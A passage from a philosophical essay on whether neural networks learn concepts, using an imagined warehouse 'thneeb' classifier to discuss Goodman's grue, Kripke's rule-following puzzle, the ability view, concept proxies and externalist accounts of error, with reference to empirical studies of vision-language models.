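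The commenter offered two test cases. One is parity over a small hidden subset of the inputs, with occasional errors in the labels. A tiny circuit can compute it almost perfectly, but networks need exponential size to learn it. The other is predicting how proteins fold, which networks managed after scientists had failed for decades. It is hard to think of a measure by which parity is complicated and protein folding is simple. Without such a measure, the commenter wrote, statistical learning theory "makes no prediction whatsoever" about how deep networks behave on new examples. Another commenter cited a mathematical analysis that helps engineers choose settings for large networks. The first commenter replied that such results still need checking in practice, unlike the unconditional theorems of classical learning theory.

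Davis tentatively replied that noisy parity may be harder than it sounds, because every wrong bit inverts the answer, and that protein folding may be easier, because otherwise evolution wouldn't have solved it. Davis added that a small circuit can be hard to find among the many others that might have produced the same evidence, and granted that this was probably the commenter's point. These remarks about two problems are plausible, but they don't supply the missing measure.

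A different commenter complained that calling a network just a function approximator is like calling a tiger just a set of atoms. Davis answered that the post was meant for people who hadn't read the standard textbooks, and that different readers need to hear different things. This reply defends the post more than the claim that a network is just a function approximator. The post also relies on more than the dataset to explain generalisation. Davis writes that good generalisation came as a surprise, since one would expect a function with more parameters than examples to give nonsense on new inputs. Davis explains it partly by saying that very large networks can fit the data with simpler functions.

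*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Davis, contains a more careful version of the view. One character says that engineers specify the training distribution and leave the details of fitting it to the network's architecture. The other gives the example of arithmetic with remainders, for numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The shortest program that gets all of those right would probably get larger numbers right too, although countless other programs that fit the same numbers would not. But this result depends on the training examples, the test examples and the search for the *shortest* program, and a different search might give a different result. The first character agrees that there are facts about which training methods and data lead to which behaviour outside the training distribution.

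On this version of the data-fitting view, we can predict that a network of a certain design, trained in a certain way on these photographs, will probably classify the blue thneeb by colour, as the networks of Scimeca and colleagues mostly did. That prediction is useful, but it comes from experiments with networks, not from P(Y|X), so it gives no special support to the idea that a model *only* fits the process that produced its data.

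### Learning as derivation

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, also treat classifiers as estimating the probabilities of a data-generation process, but they deny that a low error rate amounts to learning. On their definition, a machine learns a target function, if one exists, when each of its outputs has a proper derivation, meaning a chain of logical steps from axioms, definitions and recorded observations. The derivation cannot use a blanket assumption about the data as a premise, such as that all examples come independently from one distribution. Kim and Kang call Valiant-style guarantees circular because they presuppose the structure that the machine was supposed to learn. This criticism seems too harsh, because one can assume that a fixed distribution exists without assuming what it is, and finding out from a sample how well a rule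 does under that distribution is real progress.

A program that counts dark pixels passes Kim and Kang's test for "has an even number of dark pixels", because counting is a derivation that works for every picture. The test is harder to apply to thneeb shape. If shape is a mathematical function, it needs a definition, which the designers lack. If it is an empirical function, such as the label a worker would give, its values depend on the world, so Kim and Kang require a derivation that uses the record. But the warehouse's record contains no blue thneebs, and nothing in it implies what the worker would call one.

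By this standard the network has learned neither the shape nor the colour rule. The only empirical case Kim and Kang prove learnable is the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised body of text. People would also fail this standard with thneebs, since a worker who recognises a blue one at a glance has not derived anything from axioms. Most people who ask whether a network has learned a shape would be satisfied if it could do what the worker does.

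## The view that no fact settles which concept was learned

Judging a network by whether it can do what the warehouse worker does assumes that the worker's behaviour shows which concept the worker has. Sceptics who follow Kripke deny that behaviour can show this for either workers or networks. They hold that nothing a person has done or would do makes it a fact that the person means one concept rather than a rival that fits the same behaviour equally well.

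### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) presents an older puzzle. An object is grue if someone examines it before some future moment t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Each one fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

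The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why he thought "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Neither grammar nor logic gives a reason to prefer one vocabulary to the other.

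Goodman chose between "green" and "grue" by looking at how people have used them. People have made many more predictions with "green", so it is better entrenched and should be preferred. This describes how people choose their predictions, but a network doesn't inherit their habits. Entrenchment is therefore a better guide to what designers will expect of a network than to what it will do. Others reply that green is a more natural category than grue.

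### Plus and quus

Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asks which concept a person was using in the first place. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
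x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, 5 is the answer that matches what you meant before, and 125 is a mistake. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic doesn't doubt your arithmetic or your memory. The fact would have to rule out quus and show why you *ought* to answer 125, not just predict that you will.

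Kripke considers about ten candidates for the fact that settles what you meant. One is that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot, but by "count" you may have meant "quount", which matches counting for all the heaps you have met. Any rule you offer to explain "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way. It also doesn't help that plus is simpler than quus. Simplicity might help us choose between two hypotheses about what you meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about.

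The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Kripke defines a "tabair" as a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is there. If you have never been there, your past use of "table" is fully consistent with the word meaning "tabair".

### Why not appeal to dispositions?

Perhaps meaning plus by "+" consists in being disposed to give sums. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and you were similarly disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" long before anyone asked. Kripke has three objections to this view.

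Your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that you would die before you could add them. *Skaddition* agrees with addition for all the numbers you could ever manage and gives 5 for the rest, so your dispositions fit both functions. We could ask what you would say with a bigger brain and a longer life, but Kripke replies that nobody knows, and that such a brain might drive you mad. If we include the condition "provided you carried out your intention to add", we have assumed what the sceptic asked us to explain.

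People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would naturally say that this person means plus and gets it wrong. But if people mean whatever function their answers follow, this person means a different function and makes no mistakes.

Finally, a disposition describes what you will say, but Kripke wanted a fact that determines what you should say. He thought nearly all the other objections reduced to this one.

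The argument may not need finitude. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, points to a footnote in which Kripke calls finitude a ladder that can be kicked away. In Guardo's example, x "grus" y equalled x + y in the past but always equals 5 from now on. Even if people had already answered every possible addition problem, their record would fit both plus and grus, which give different answers today.

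### Shape and quape

Suppose the warehouse designers fix the problem with red thneebs by photographing thneebs and other objects in every colour. Nothing on the shelves is more than a metre wide. Say that an object has the thneeb *quape* if it is at most a metre wide and has the thneeb shape, or if it is wider than a metre and is a cube. All the worker's labels fit both the shape and the quape. A labelled photograph of a two-metre thneeb would rule out this quape, but it wouldn't rule out a similar quape that switches to cubes at ten metres.

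The designers and the worker face Kripke's puzzle with a different word. The network's case is different once the designers freeze it, which means they stop changing its weights. There is no doubt about which function a frozen network computes, because it is a complete rule for a finite number of pictures, whereas there is no end to the sums a person might face. We can find out how it classifies a two-metre thneeb by showing it a picture of one, without having to imagine a bigger brain.

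A sceptic could still raise doubts about the hardware. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains an argument from Kripke's 1984 lecture. Real machines break down, but "malfunctioning" does not name a physical property. Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program we take it to be running. A calculator that gives zero for enormous numbers might be multiplying badly, or it might be correctly computing "nultiplication", a function that equals zero for such numbers. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the standard account of physical computation escapes this criticism without circularity. The designers of a frozen classifier intend the chip to run a particular file of weights, so they can tell a hardware fault from a correct output.

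The engineers can't tell from the file whether a correct output of the program is a correct use of *thneeb*. Suppose the frozen network accepts thneebs of every colour and size, but rejects any thneeb in clear plastic wrap. One engineer thinks it uses the concept of the shape and makes a systematic error, while another thinks it uses the concept "unwrapped thneeb" and makes no error. They agree about its output on every possible picture, so no further test of its outputs could settle which of them is right.

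The same problem arises with the person who answers 10 to 6 + 5 and with the network that labelled a panda "gibbon". In each case, the standard for calling the answer an error has to come from something other than the outputs. Kripke's argument therefore applies to the network only in part. It shows that the network's function alone doesn't determine which of its departures from shape are mistakes, but not that the function itself is indeterminate.

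### Correction by a community

In the solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, there is no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for. There are only conditions under which people may say that Jones means plus by "plus", and a use for saying so. They may say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough. If a shopper hands over a slip reading "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five red apples, nobody needs further justification for saying that the grocer means five by "five". Someone alone on an island from birth has nobody to disagree with, so whatever seems right to that person will be right.

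This gives the engineers a usable answer. Rejecting the wrapped thneeb is an error because the people who use the word "thneeb" would correct it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) points out that a community goes on correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases. That is true of benchmarks, but if the network were used in a warehouse, somebody would notice the missing stock and retrain it.

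The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community has the same problem as a single person. Its dispositions are finite too, so they also fit skaddition, and whatever seems right to the whole community will be right. This objection seems decisive against the view that agreement is the missing fact. It does less damage to the modest claim about when people may *say* that someone means plus, but that claim doesn't explain how everybody could be wrong together.

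### Refined dispositions and basic intentions

Defenders of dispositions have tried to separate those that fix a concept from those that produce mistakes. In *Rule‐Following II*, a survey of recent work, Reiland (2024) describes a proposal by Jared Warren that counts only general and stable dispositions. A general disposition operates in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, in which nothing interferes with the person's thinking. A stable one gives the same answer when the person rechecks. A careless slip in a sum disappears on rechecking, so it doesn't count. To deal with the problem that people have only finitely many dispositions, Warren builds complex dispositions out of simple ones.

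Critics reply that Warren needs to define "normal" so that calling a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower a "table" counts as correct, without assuming that the speaker means table rather than tabair. Guardo asks why only the dispositions without the mistakes should fix the meaning, rather than all of them. A frozen network adds a difficulty for stability, because it gives the same output every time it receives the same picture, even when that output is a mistake. Rechecking with a photograph from another angle would catch some errors, but the network would reject the wrapped thneeb from every angle.

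Reiland also argues that Kripke's demand that a meaning should guide you applies to using words, which people do intentionally. It doesn't apply to what a mind represents, which is more basic, since nobody can act intentionally without already representing something. A classifier presumably isn't trying to use "thneeb" correctly, so a dispositional account of its concept needn't explain how the concept guides it. This removes much of what Kripke thought was the main objection to dispositional accounts, although the problem of mistakes remains.

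Another reply is that meaning something is a basic state that can't be explained in terms of anything else. Kripke called this desperate, because a finite mind would somehow have to contain the answers to endless new cases. Crispin Wright answered that ordinary intentions also cover endless new cases. If you intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on your land, your intention covers trespassers you have never thought about. The designers' intention to find all thneebs is similarly open-ended. If Wright is correct, it covers wrapped thneebs and could determine what counts as an error, whatever the network computes.

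### Pettit on properties we can't define

People seem to try to classify things correctly by properties they can't define, such as being a game or having a regular shape. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, the philosopher Philip Pettit explains how creatures like us could come to do this, starting from abilities that don't involve following rules.

They begin with sensitisation. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors comes to peck at new triangular doors that differ in other ways. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon, or a simple robot built to do the same, believes a door is triangular. But neither can think about triangularity itself, or try to get it right.

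Joint action requires more, because hunters who agree to look for a certain kind of animal have to think about the kind as well as the animal in front of them. But if two of them disagree about an animal, each might still just walk away.

Teaching lets people try to track a property while knowing that they may fail, which is what Pettit means by following a rule. A teacher and a learner assume that they are tracking the same property, so when they disagree, they conclude that at least one of them is wrong. They look for something that could have misled one of them, such as distance or colour blindness, and other people's judgements help them find it. Pettit compares them to friends who know a route across the mountains but could not draw it. At each landmark the friends can usually tell where to go next, and they correct each other when they differ.

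On this account, the frozen network resembles the pigeon. It may be sensitised to the thneeb shape, but it isn't following a rule, because it can't treat its own answer about the wrapped thneeb as something to get right, though the people around it can. A sceptic will ask why the pigeon is sensitised to triangles rather than to some quus-like rival. Pettit's procedure starts from disagreement, so it would never expose a rival that everyone shared. Pettit accepts that a whole generation can miss a property, and mentions a suggestion that people before the 1860s missed the colour violet. The account explains well how people come to treat a property as something they can get wrong, but it is less convincing about which property that is.

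### Turning the puzzle into a test

Barman and colleagues argue that if a finite record never establishes a rule, high benchmark scores don't establish that a language model has learned one. They propose testing whether a model can state a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get harder, and tried this on ten models.

One experiment used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give the formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. When asked only to solve the second problem of each pair, Qwen3-32B was right 91.6 per cent of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. With a wider range of numbers,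 Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 per cent. Of the 191 problems for which it had found the correct formula, it answered 181 correctly with the original range but only 90 with the wider one.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to show every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on five-digit numbers to 39 per cent on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 had a correct sequence of steps.

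These results are good evidence that a model can give correct answers without carrying out the rule it was asked to use, but weaker evidence about which concept it has. A person adding 35-digit numbers mentally would make mistakes too, and we would say that the person meant plus and slipped. Barman and colleagues answer that slips should build up gradually, whereas in their other addition tests accuracy collapsed once the numbers were longer than those in training. That is a fair empirical reason to suspect that those models had learned something other than addition, but Kripke's sceptic would not be persuaded even by a perfect score, because it would still be a finite record. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026.

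Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic and geometry because they could work out the correct answers to new cases independently, so the method would be hard to use on thneebs.

### Symmetry as a way of going on

A few examples can sometimes settle how a pattern continues, if we also know what should make no difference. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that turn one list into another. Suppose all we know about a function is that it turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, or it might be a quus-like function that reverses this list but leaves [2, 4, 3] as it is.

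Lewis and colleagues require that deleting items before applying the function give the same result as deleting them afterwards. The quus-like function fails this requirement on [2, 4, 3]. If we delete the 4 first, we have [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2]. If we apply the function first, the list stays [2, 4, 3], and deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3]. Suppose we also require that replacing items with others before applying the function give the same result as replacing them afterwards. Then the function must swap any pair, so its output for [2, 4, 3] must have 4 before 2, 3 before 2, and 3 before 4, which is [3, 4, 2]. With both requirements, the single example determines the function's output for every list.

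We can use the same idea to choose among the four functions that fit the labels in the original warehouse. If we require that recolouring an object never changes its label, a blue thneeb must get the same label as a red one, which leaves only the shape-recogniser. Requiring that enlarging an object never changes its label also rules out the thneeb quape.

But if we require instead that *reshaping* an object never changes its label, the same photographs leave only the red-recogniser. The photographs don't determine which requirement to impose, so the designers have to decide that colour shouldn't matter. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could ask about the symmetries what Kripke asked about plus. They also note that ordinary column addition doesn't fit their framework, because carrying makes each digit depend on its neighbours. Symmetries can still be useful to designers, who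 may find it much easier to say what shouldn't affect a shape than to define the shape.

### Does the argument prove too much?

If no fact settles whether a network learned shape or quape, no fact settles whether the worker means shape or quape either. The argument would leave everyone without determinate concepts, including the sceptic, whose own words would then mean nothing. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable", which is why Wittgenstein, on Kripke's reading, looks for a way to keep ordinary talk of meaning.

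An argument with an absurd conclusion must contain a mistake, but we can't locate the mistake from the absurdity alone. Colin McGinn observed that lacking a theory of something is not in itself a good reason to doubt that it exists. That seems right, so we can still say that people mean addition by "plus" while philosophers disagree about why.

The argument's generality also limits its use in the dispute about classifiers. Someone who uses it to show that a network never really learned shape can't say that it learned red instead, since "red" has quus-like rivals too. They also can't say that the worker labelled by shape. A critic may still think that one of the replies works for people and not for networks, as Pettit's account of rule-following suggests. But then the case against the network rests on something that people have and it lacks, such as the ability to learn from a disagreement,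 rather than on the finite record that they share.

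## The view that using a concept competently is enough

Children learn the word "cup" without first being given a definition. We say they have learned it once they can usually pick out cups, including cups they have never seen. On the ability view, having a concept is just having this sort of ability, so a network could have the concept of a shape in the same way, to a greater or lesser degree.

Freiesleben doubts that anyone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for being a concept, and so works with a version of this view that describes what concepts do. In their abstractional role, concepts let people sort things: someone who has learned "metro" can decide fairly competently whether it applies to a given railway. In their functional role, they let people carry out further tasks. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums that she has never seen. If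 she can't yet add negative numbers, she has learned it less well than a child who can.

On the ability view, a concept can be learned to a greater or lesser degree, so the network that recognises every thneeb except those in clear plastic wrap has learned the shape well but not completely, much as the child has learned addition. This won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but on the ability view the standard comes from people's judgements, and a network doesn't have to meet a higher standard than a person.

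Rule and Piantadosi also deny that having a concept is all or nothing. They are answering Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a concept. To learn that a dax is anything small or red, Fodor said, you have to form that hypothesis and test it, so you must already be able to think "small or red". The argument extends to networks, because programmers fix the range of possible weights before training, and training only selects among them. But Fodor once suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only for use as a hypothesis, not for reasoning or perception. A defender of the ability view can reply similarly that the weights of a good thneeb-sorter were always possible, but the network couldn't sort thneebs until it was trained.

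### What a shape classifier would have to do

To fill the first role, the network would have to accept thneebs that are blue, furry, enormous or facing the other way, and reject red objects of other shapes. Examples in which shape conflicts with another cue, such as color, test this directly.

The second role calls for transfer to new tasks. Suppose the designers want to sort thneebs by the box they fit into. Engineers often reuse most of a trained network and adjust it with a few new pictures. If the network had learned the shape, this should take far fewer pictures than starting again, whereas a red-recogniser would benefit much less from its earlier training. Freiesleben takes the general success of this practice as evidence that networks learn more than quirks of one dataset. That success doesn't show that they learn the concepts people use, because a network that tells sweaters from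 shoes might rely on outline, on shoelaces, or on a knitted texture that people ignore, and any of these could help with other tasks.

It also seems reasonable to expect the network's mistakes to occur when the shape is hard to see, and not when something irrelevant to shape changes. People miss a thneeb in poor light, but faint noise doesn't make them call a panda a gibbon. Freiesleben says that a panda's shape should overrule its fur, even if the fur looks gibbon-like to a classifier. Requiring the network to make all the mistakes people make seems too strict, since a network that saw better than people in the dark would fail that test.

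### How children learn what a dax is

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children a blue wooden U about two inches across and called it a "dax". Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes how they then brought out seven other toys, and either held up one and asked whether it was a dax or held up two and asked which one was. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) reports that the sizes were in the ratio 1 : 1.25 : 4 and that the other materials were sponge and cloth-covered wood. Two- and three-year-olds and adults extended the word to toys of the same shape in other sizes and materials, but not to toys of another shape. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

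A single dax is as ambiguous an example as the red thneebs were, because "dax" could mean anything of that shape, anything of that size or anything made of wood. The children generalized by shape, although nothing in the example indicated that they should. Van der Zee and colleagues taught a border collie named Gable to fetch a furry blue "dax", and he generalized by size at first. He chose an object of the dax's size over a larger one in ten trials out of ten, but chose an object of the dax's shape over one of another shape in one trial out of eight. After 39 days with the dax, he tended to go by texture instead.

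This evidence comes from only one dog, and the results of a second test were less clear. Gable matched size in 13 of 18 trials and shape in 12 of 19. Still, he reliably knew the names of 43 toys, so an animal can learn many names without extending new ones as people do.

Psychologists disagree about why children attend to shape when they hear a new noun. Some think it is a habit children learn because many early English nouns, such as "cup" and "table", name things that are alike in shape. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested this by training 17-month-olds for nine weeks on names for objects grouped by shape. *Beyond modeling abstractions* reports that these children developed this shape bias earlier than usual and that their vocabularies grew much more than those of a control group.

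Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review 30 years of this research in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They admit that the early samples were small by today's standards, but consider the effect robust. The number of words a child can say predicts the effect better than age does, and the effect varies with the language the child is learning. In one study, children saw objects with four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs. English-learning children applied an object's name to others of the same shape. Japanese-learning children, who heard the name with wording that Japanese uses for animate things, also required the same texture.

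Others think that children already understand that objects come in kinds, and treat shape as a good clue to the kind. In *How specific is the shape bias?*, three-year-olds chose by shape both when extending a name and when asked for an object of the same kind. This counts against the idea that attending to shape is a habit tied to naming. But these children were about a year and a half older than those in the training study, and a habit that began with words could have spread to other tasks by then. The dispute matters for the comparison with networks because gradient descent could plausibly produce a habit of attending to shape, while an understanding of kinds might require more than labelled pictures.

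To pass the dax test, a child also has to know that shape matters, but not how the parts of a shape fit together. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the right answer matches the dax's shape exactly and the wrong one looks very different. Older children and adults put function ahead of shape when they know what an object is for, according to *Beyond the Shape of Things*, which mentions slippers that look like rabbits.

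No one checks the children against a definition of the U shape at any point. If learning a shape required such a check, hardly anyone would have learned one, which is a good reason to try judging networks by competence too.

### Boge's concept proxies

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that a network can perform as if it had a concept without having it. Boge's standard for having a concept is fairly modest and draws partly on the work of the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Camp imagines a dog that treats one neighbour sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and another neighbour always as a threat. The dog seems to have separate concepts of the two neighbours and the two roles, which it can combine in different ways. Camp also requires that an animal be able to represent things that aren't in front of it.

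Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, whom Boge also follows, require a small network of related concepts. To have the concept of one colour, an animal must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as two shapes. They credit such a network to Alex, a parrot who could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even when the objects were new to him. A classifier that can only answer "thneeb" or "not a thneeb" can't pass Alex's test, however well it sorts, because it can't indicate in what respect two objects differ.

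According to Boge, networks develop functional concept proxies. These are in the network itself, unlike the proxies discussed earlier, which were cues in the pictures. For a set of tasks T, a functional concept proxy plays all the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T, but fails to do so in some task outside T. Boge's main example is a network that generated pictures of bedrooms with beds but also greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that no person would learn that beds go with smudges, so the network had probably learned only which patterns of pixels occur together. This example isn't very convincing, since a smudge could be a flaw in the drawing rather than part of what the network had learned about bedrooms.

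Another problem with the definition is that, if failing one task makes something a proxy, the child who can't add negative numbers has only a proxy for addition. Freiesleben would say that she has learned the concept incompletely. Here Freiesleben and Boge differ only in wording, but they disagree in substance about which failures matter. Boge cares most about missing links to other concepts, and doubts that training a network to minimise a single loss will produce those links.

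### Inference and reasons

Other philosophers treat such links as central. Boge reports that Andy Clark required a system to adapt an old skill to a new kind of problem, not just apply it to new cases. A network might recognise dogs without connecting them to legs, fur and ears, and would then be unable to solve a problem that depended on that connection.

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to make the same noise at the same things. The parrot may sort red things just as well, but it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that something red all over isn't green, and it can't use one claim as a reason for another. Someone with the concept of the thneeb shape should likewise know that painting a thneeb won't change its shape and that cutting it in half probably will.

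*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that deep networks produce what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowledge how, but generally don't produce knowledge with a rationale because they are opaque. That seems right about ordinary classifiers, which give users a label but no reason to believe it.

Defenders of this view can reply that people often fail these tests too. Kucker and colleagues describe children of about one who recognise things by their parts, such as a duck's bill or a car's wheels, and who could hardly explain why. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar objection to tests of reasoning, arguing that it is odd to set models problems that most people couldn't reason through without flaws.

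This reply works fairly well against a demand for reasons, but less well against Boge, who chose a standard that dogs and parrots can meet. A defender of the ability view would do better to accept Boge's links as part of the ability. Freiesleben's functional role already covers further tasks, such as saying how two objects differ. On that view, the two-label classifier has a narrow ability at best, and the interesting cases are models that can do more.

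### Models that can talk about shape

Boge concedes that crediting networks with concepts could be much more defensible for systems that take several kinds of input. Many current models accept both pictures and text, and can generate explanations of what follows from a figure having seven sides. But the text they produce about shapes may not be properly connected to how they process pictures.

In early 2025, models that process images often failed to use shape concepts competently. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, tested 13 models. The language component of every model could correctly state how many sides each polygon from triangle to octagon has, but ten of the models recognised fewer than 1 per cent of the heptagons in pictures. GPT-4o named 92 per cent of the heptagons but gave the right number of sides for only 58 per cent. It named only 49 per cent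 of the octagons but gave the right number of sides for 71 per cent. A person who counted seven sides and knew the word "heptagon" would usually get both answers right.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such combinations matter. We can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f* be the correct way of applying a concept and F the set of ways in which people might apply it. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which:

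if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The questions in S are enough to test competence only because F is small. A model may apply the concept in a way that is not in F, answer every question in S correctly, and still misapply the concept elsewhere. This is the same underdetermination problem, but in the test instead of the training set, and it is a serious difficulty for the ability view. A short test may be poor evidence of a network's competence even when it is good evidence of a child's.

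Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no examples, where guessing would miss half, and failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which seems doubtful for students who have memorised a definition for an exam.

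Chen, Xu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, describe a more specific weakness in newer models, which may recognise each triangle when asked about it separately but miscount the triangles in a scene. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, the same scenes with and without a number printed beside each shape. The numbers raised accuracy by between 6 and 17.5 percentage points. People also lose count, and tick things off to prevent it, so much of this failure seems to come from losing track of the shapes rather than from lacking the concept of a triangle.

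Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures of traffic signs so that, for example, an octagonal stop sign became a diamond, and asked models for the shape. A model can go wrong by recognising a stop sign and giving the usual shape of one. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, raised the largest model's accuracy on the edited signs by 15.6 points and left its accuracy on ordinary signs almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models could often already detect what was in the picture, but that associations learned in training overrode it. Two much smaller models gained only 2.3 and 4.8 points on the edited signs.

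The ability view fits these results well. The larger models can identify shapes, but they don't always use that ability when they should, and a few examples can prompt them to. Boge's complaint about missing links is much weaker against these models than against the two-label classifier. Even so, the models' answers counted as right or wrong only by comparison with human judgement, because Wang and colleagues kept a picture only if two people independently gave it the intended label.

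## The view that intentions, use or history set the standard of error

The red-recogniser, too, can be wrong only by a standard that comes from outside the data. Philosophers have looked for that standard in the designers' intentions, in how people use the answers, and in the history that shaped the system.

### Designers and users

Externalism is the view that what people's words and thoughts mean depends partly on things outside them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still meant elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart, so he was wrong if he called a beech an elm. Two physically identical people could mean different things by the same word if they had learned it in different surroundings.

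Something similar could hold for networks. Suppose two warehouses train the same network from the same starting weights on the same photographs, and end up with identical files. The first warehouse wants objects of the thneeb shape, and the second wants red objects. Both networks accept a red cube. An externalist can call this an error in the first warehouse and a correct answer in the second, even though the networks are identical.

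In the 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend externalism about AI systems. They begin with Kripke's account of names, in which a name refers to whatever people first attached it to, even if later speakers have false beliefs about it. They then remove the features that fit only human minds. For a classifier, the cases that people labelled by hand can serve as the first naming.

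The label could still stand for either the property that the labelled cases share or the one that the person labelling them had in mind. The labelled thneebs share a shape, but they also share a colour, a size of under a metre and a place on the same shelves, so what they share does little to identify which property the label stands for. The worker's intention identifies it, if the worker was thinking of the shape. Cappelen and Dever also observe that when people say a network misclassified a stop sign, they presuppose that it was a stop sign detector. Anyone who complains about the red-recogniser likewise presupposes that it was supposed to be a thneeb detector.

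The designers' intention shouldn't decide what the network itself represents, because a network with random weights would then represent the thneeb shape as soon as somebody hoped it would. A stopped clock whose hands point to three is wrong at noon because its makers meant it to show the time, but nobody thinks the clock has a concept of time. Likewise, the designers' intention is enough to make accepting a red cube an error, but it doesn't show that the network has a concept of the shape and misapplied it. People who say that the network failed to learn the shape need to show only that it made an error, not that it has the concept.

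Intentions can also go out of date. Suppose the warehouse closes and a shop buys the network to find red objects for its window. The staff are happy when it picks out a red cube, and it would be odd to tell them that the network had made a mistake because of what its designers once wanted. Cappelen and Dever also give weight to what people do with a system's outputs. Where use and original intention differ, use seems the better guide to what counts as a mistake.

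Use sets a standard of error only if something can go wrong. If the staff accept whatever the network labels "thneeb" and never look at it again, their use gives no reason to call any answer an error. But if they have to fit each object into a moulded box, a red cube labelled "thneeb" won't fit, which gives them a reason to call the label an error even if nobody remembers why they bought the network.

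### From causes to functions

Perhaps the network's own past sets the standard of error. A simple causal theory holds that an internal state represents whatever causes it, so a state that dogs cause represents dogs. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain Fodor's objection to this. If a horse in bad light causes the same state, the theory gives no reason to say that the state represents dogs rather than dogs or horses in bad light. Every apparent mistake then counts as correct, because its cause is added with an "or" to what the state represents. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

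Under the simple causal theory, the red-recogniser makes no error when it calls a red cube a "thneeb". Red cubes cause it to answer "thneeb", so "thneeb" means "red thneeb or red cube or any other red thing". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats the possibility of error as essential to representation, and the simple causal theory rules it out.

Teleosemantic theories explain how error is possible by appealing to functions. On the usual account, a thing's function is what selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete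 any. In the same way, a state could have the function of responding to cats, and so represent cats, even when it is set off by crumpled paper blowing past.

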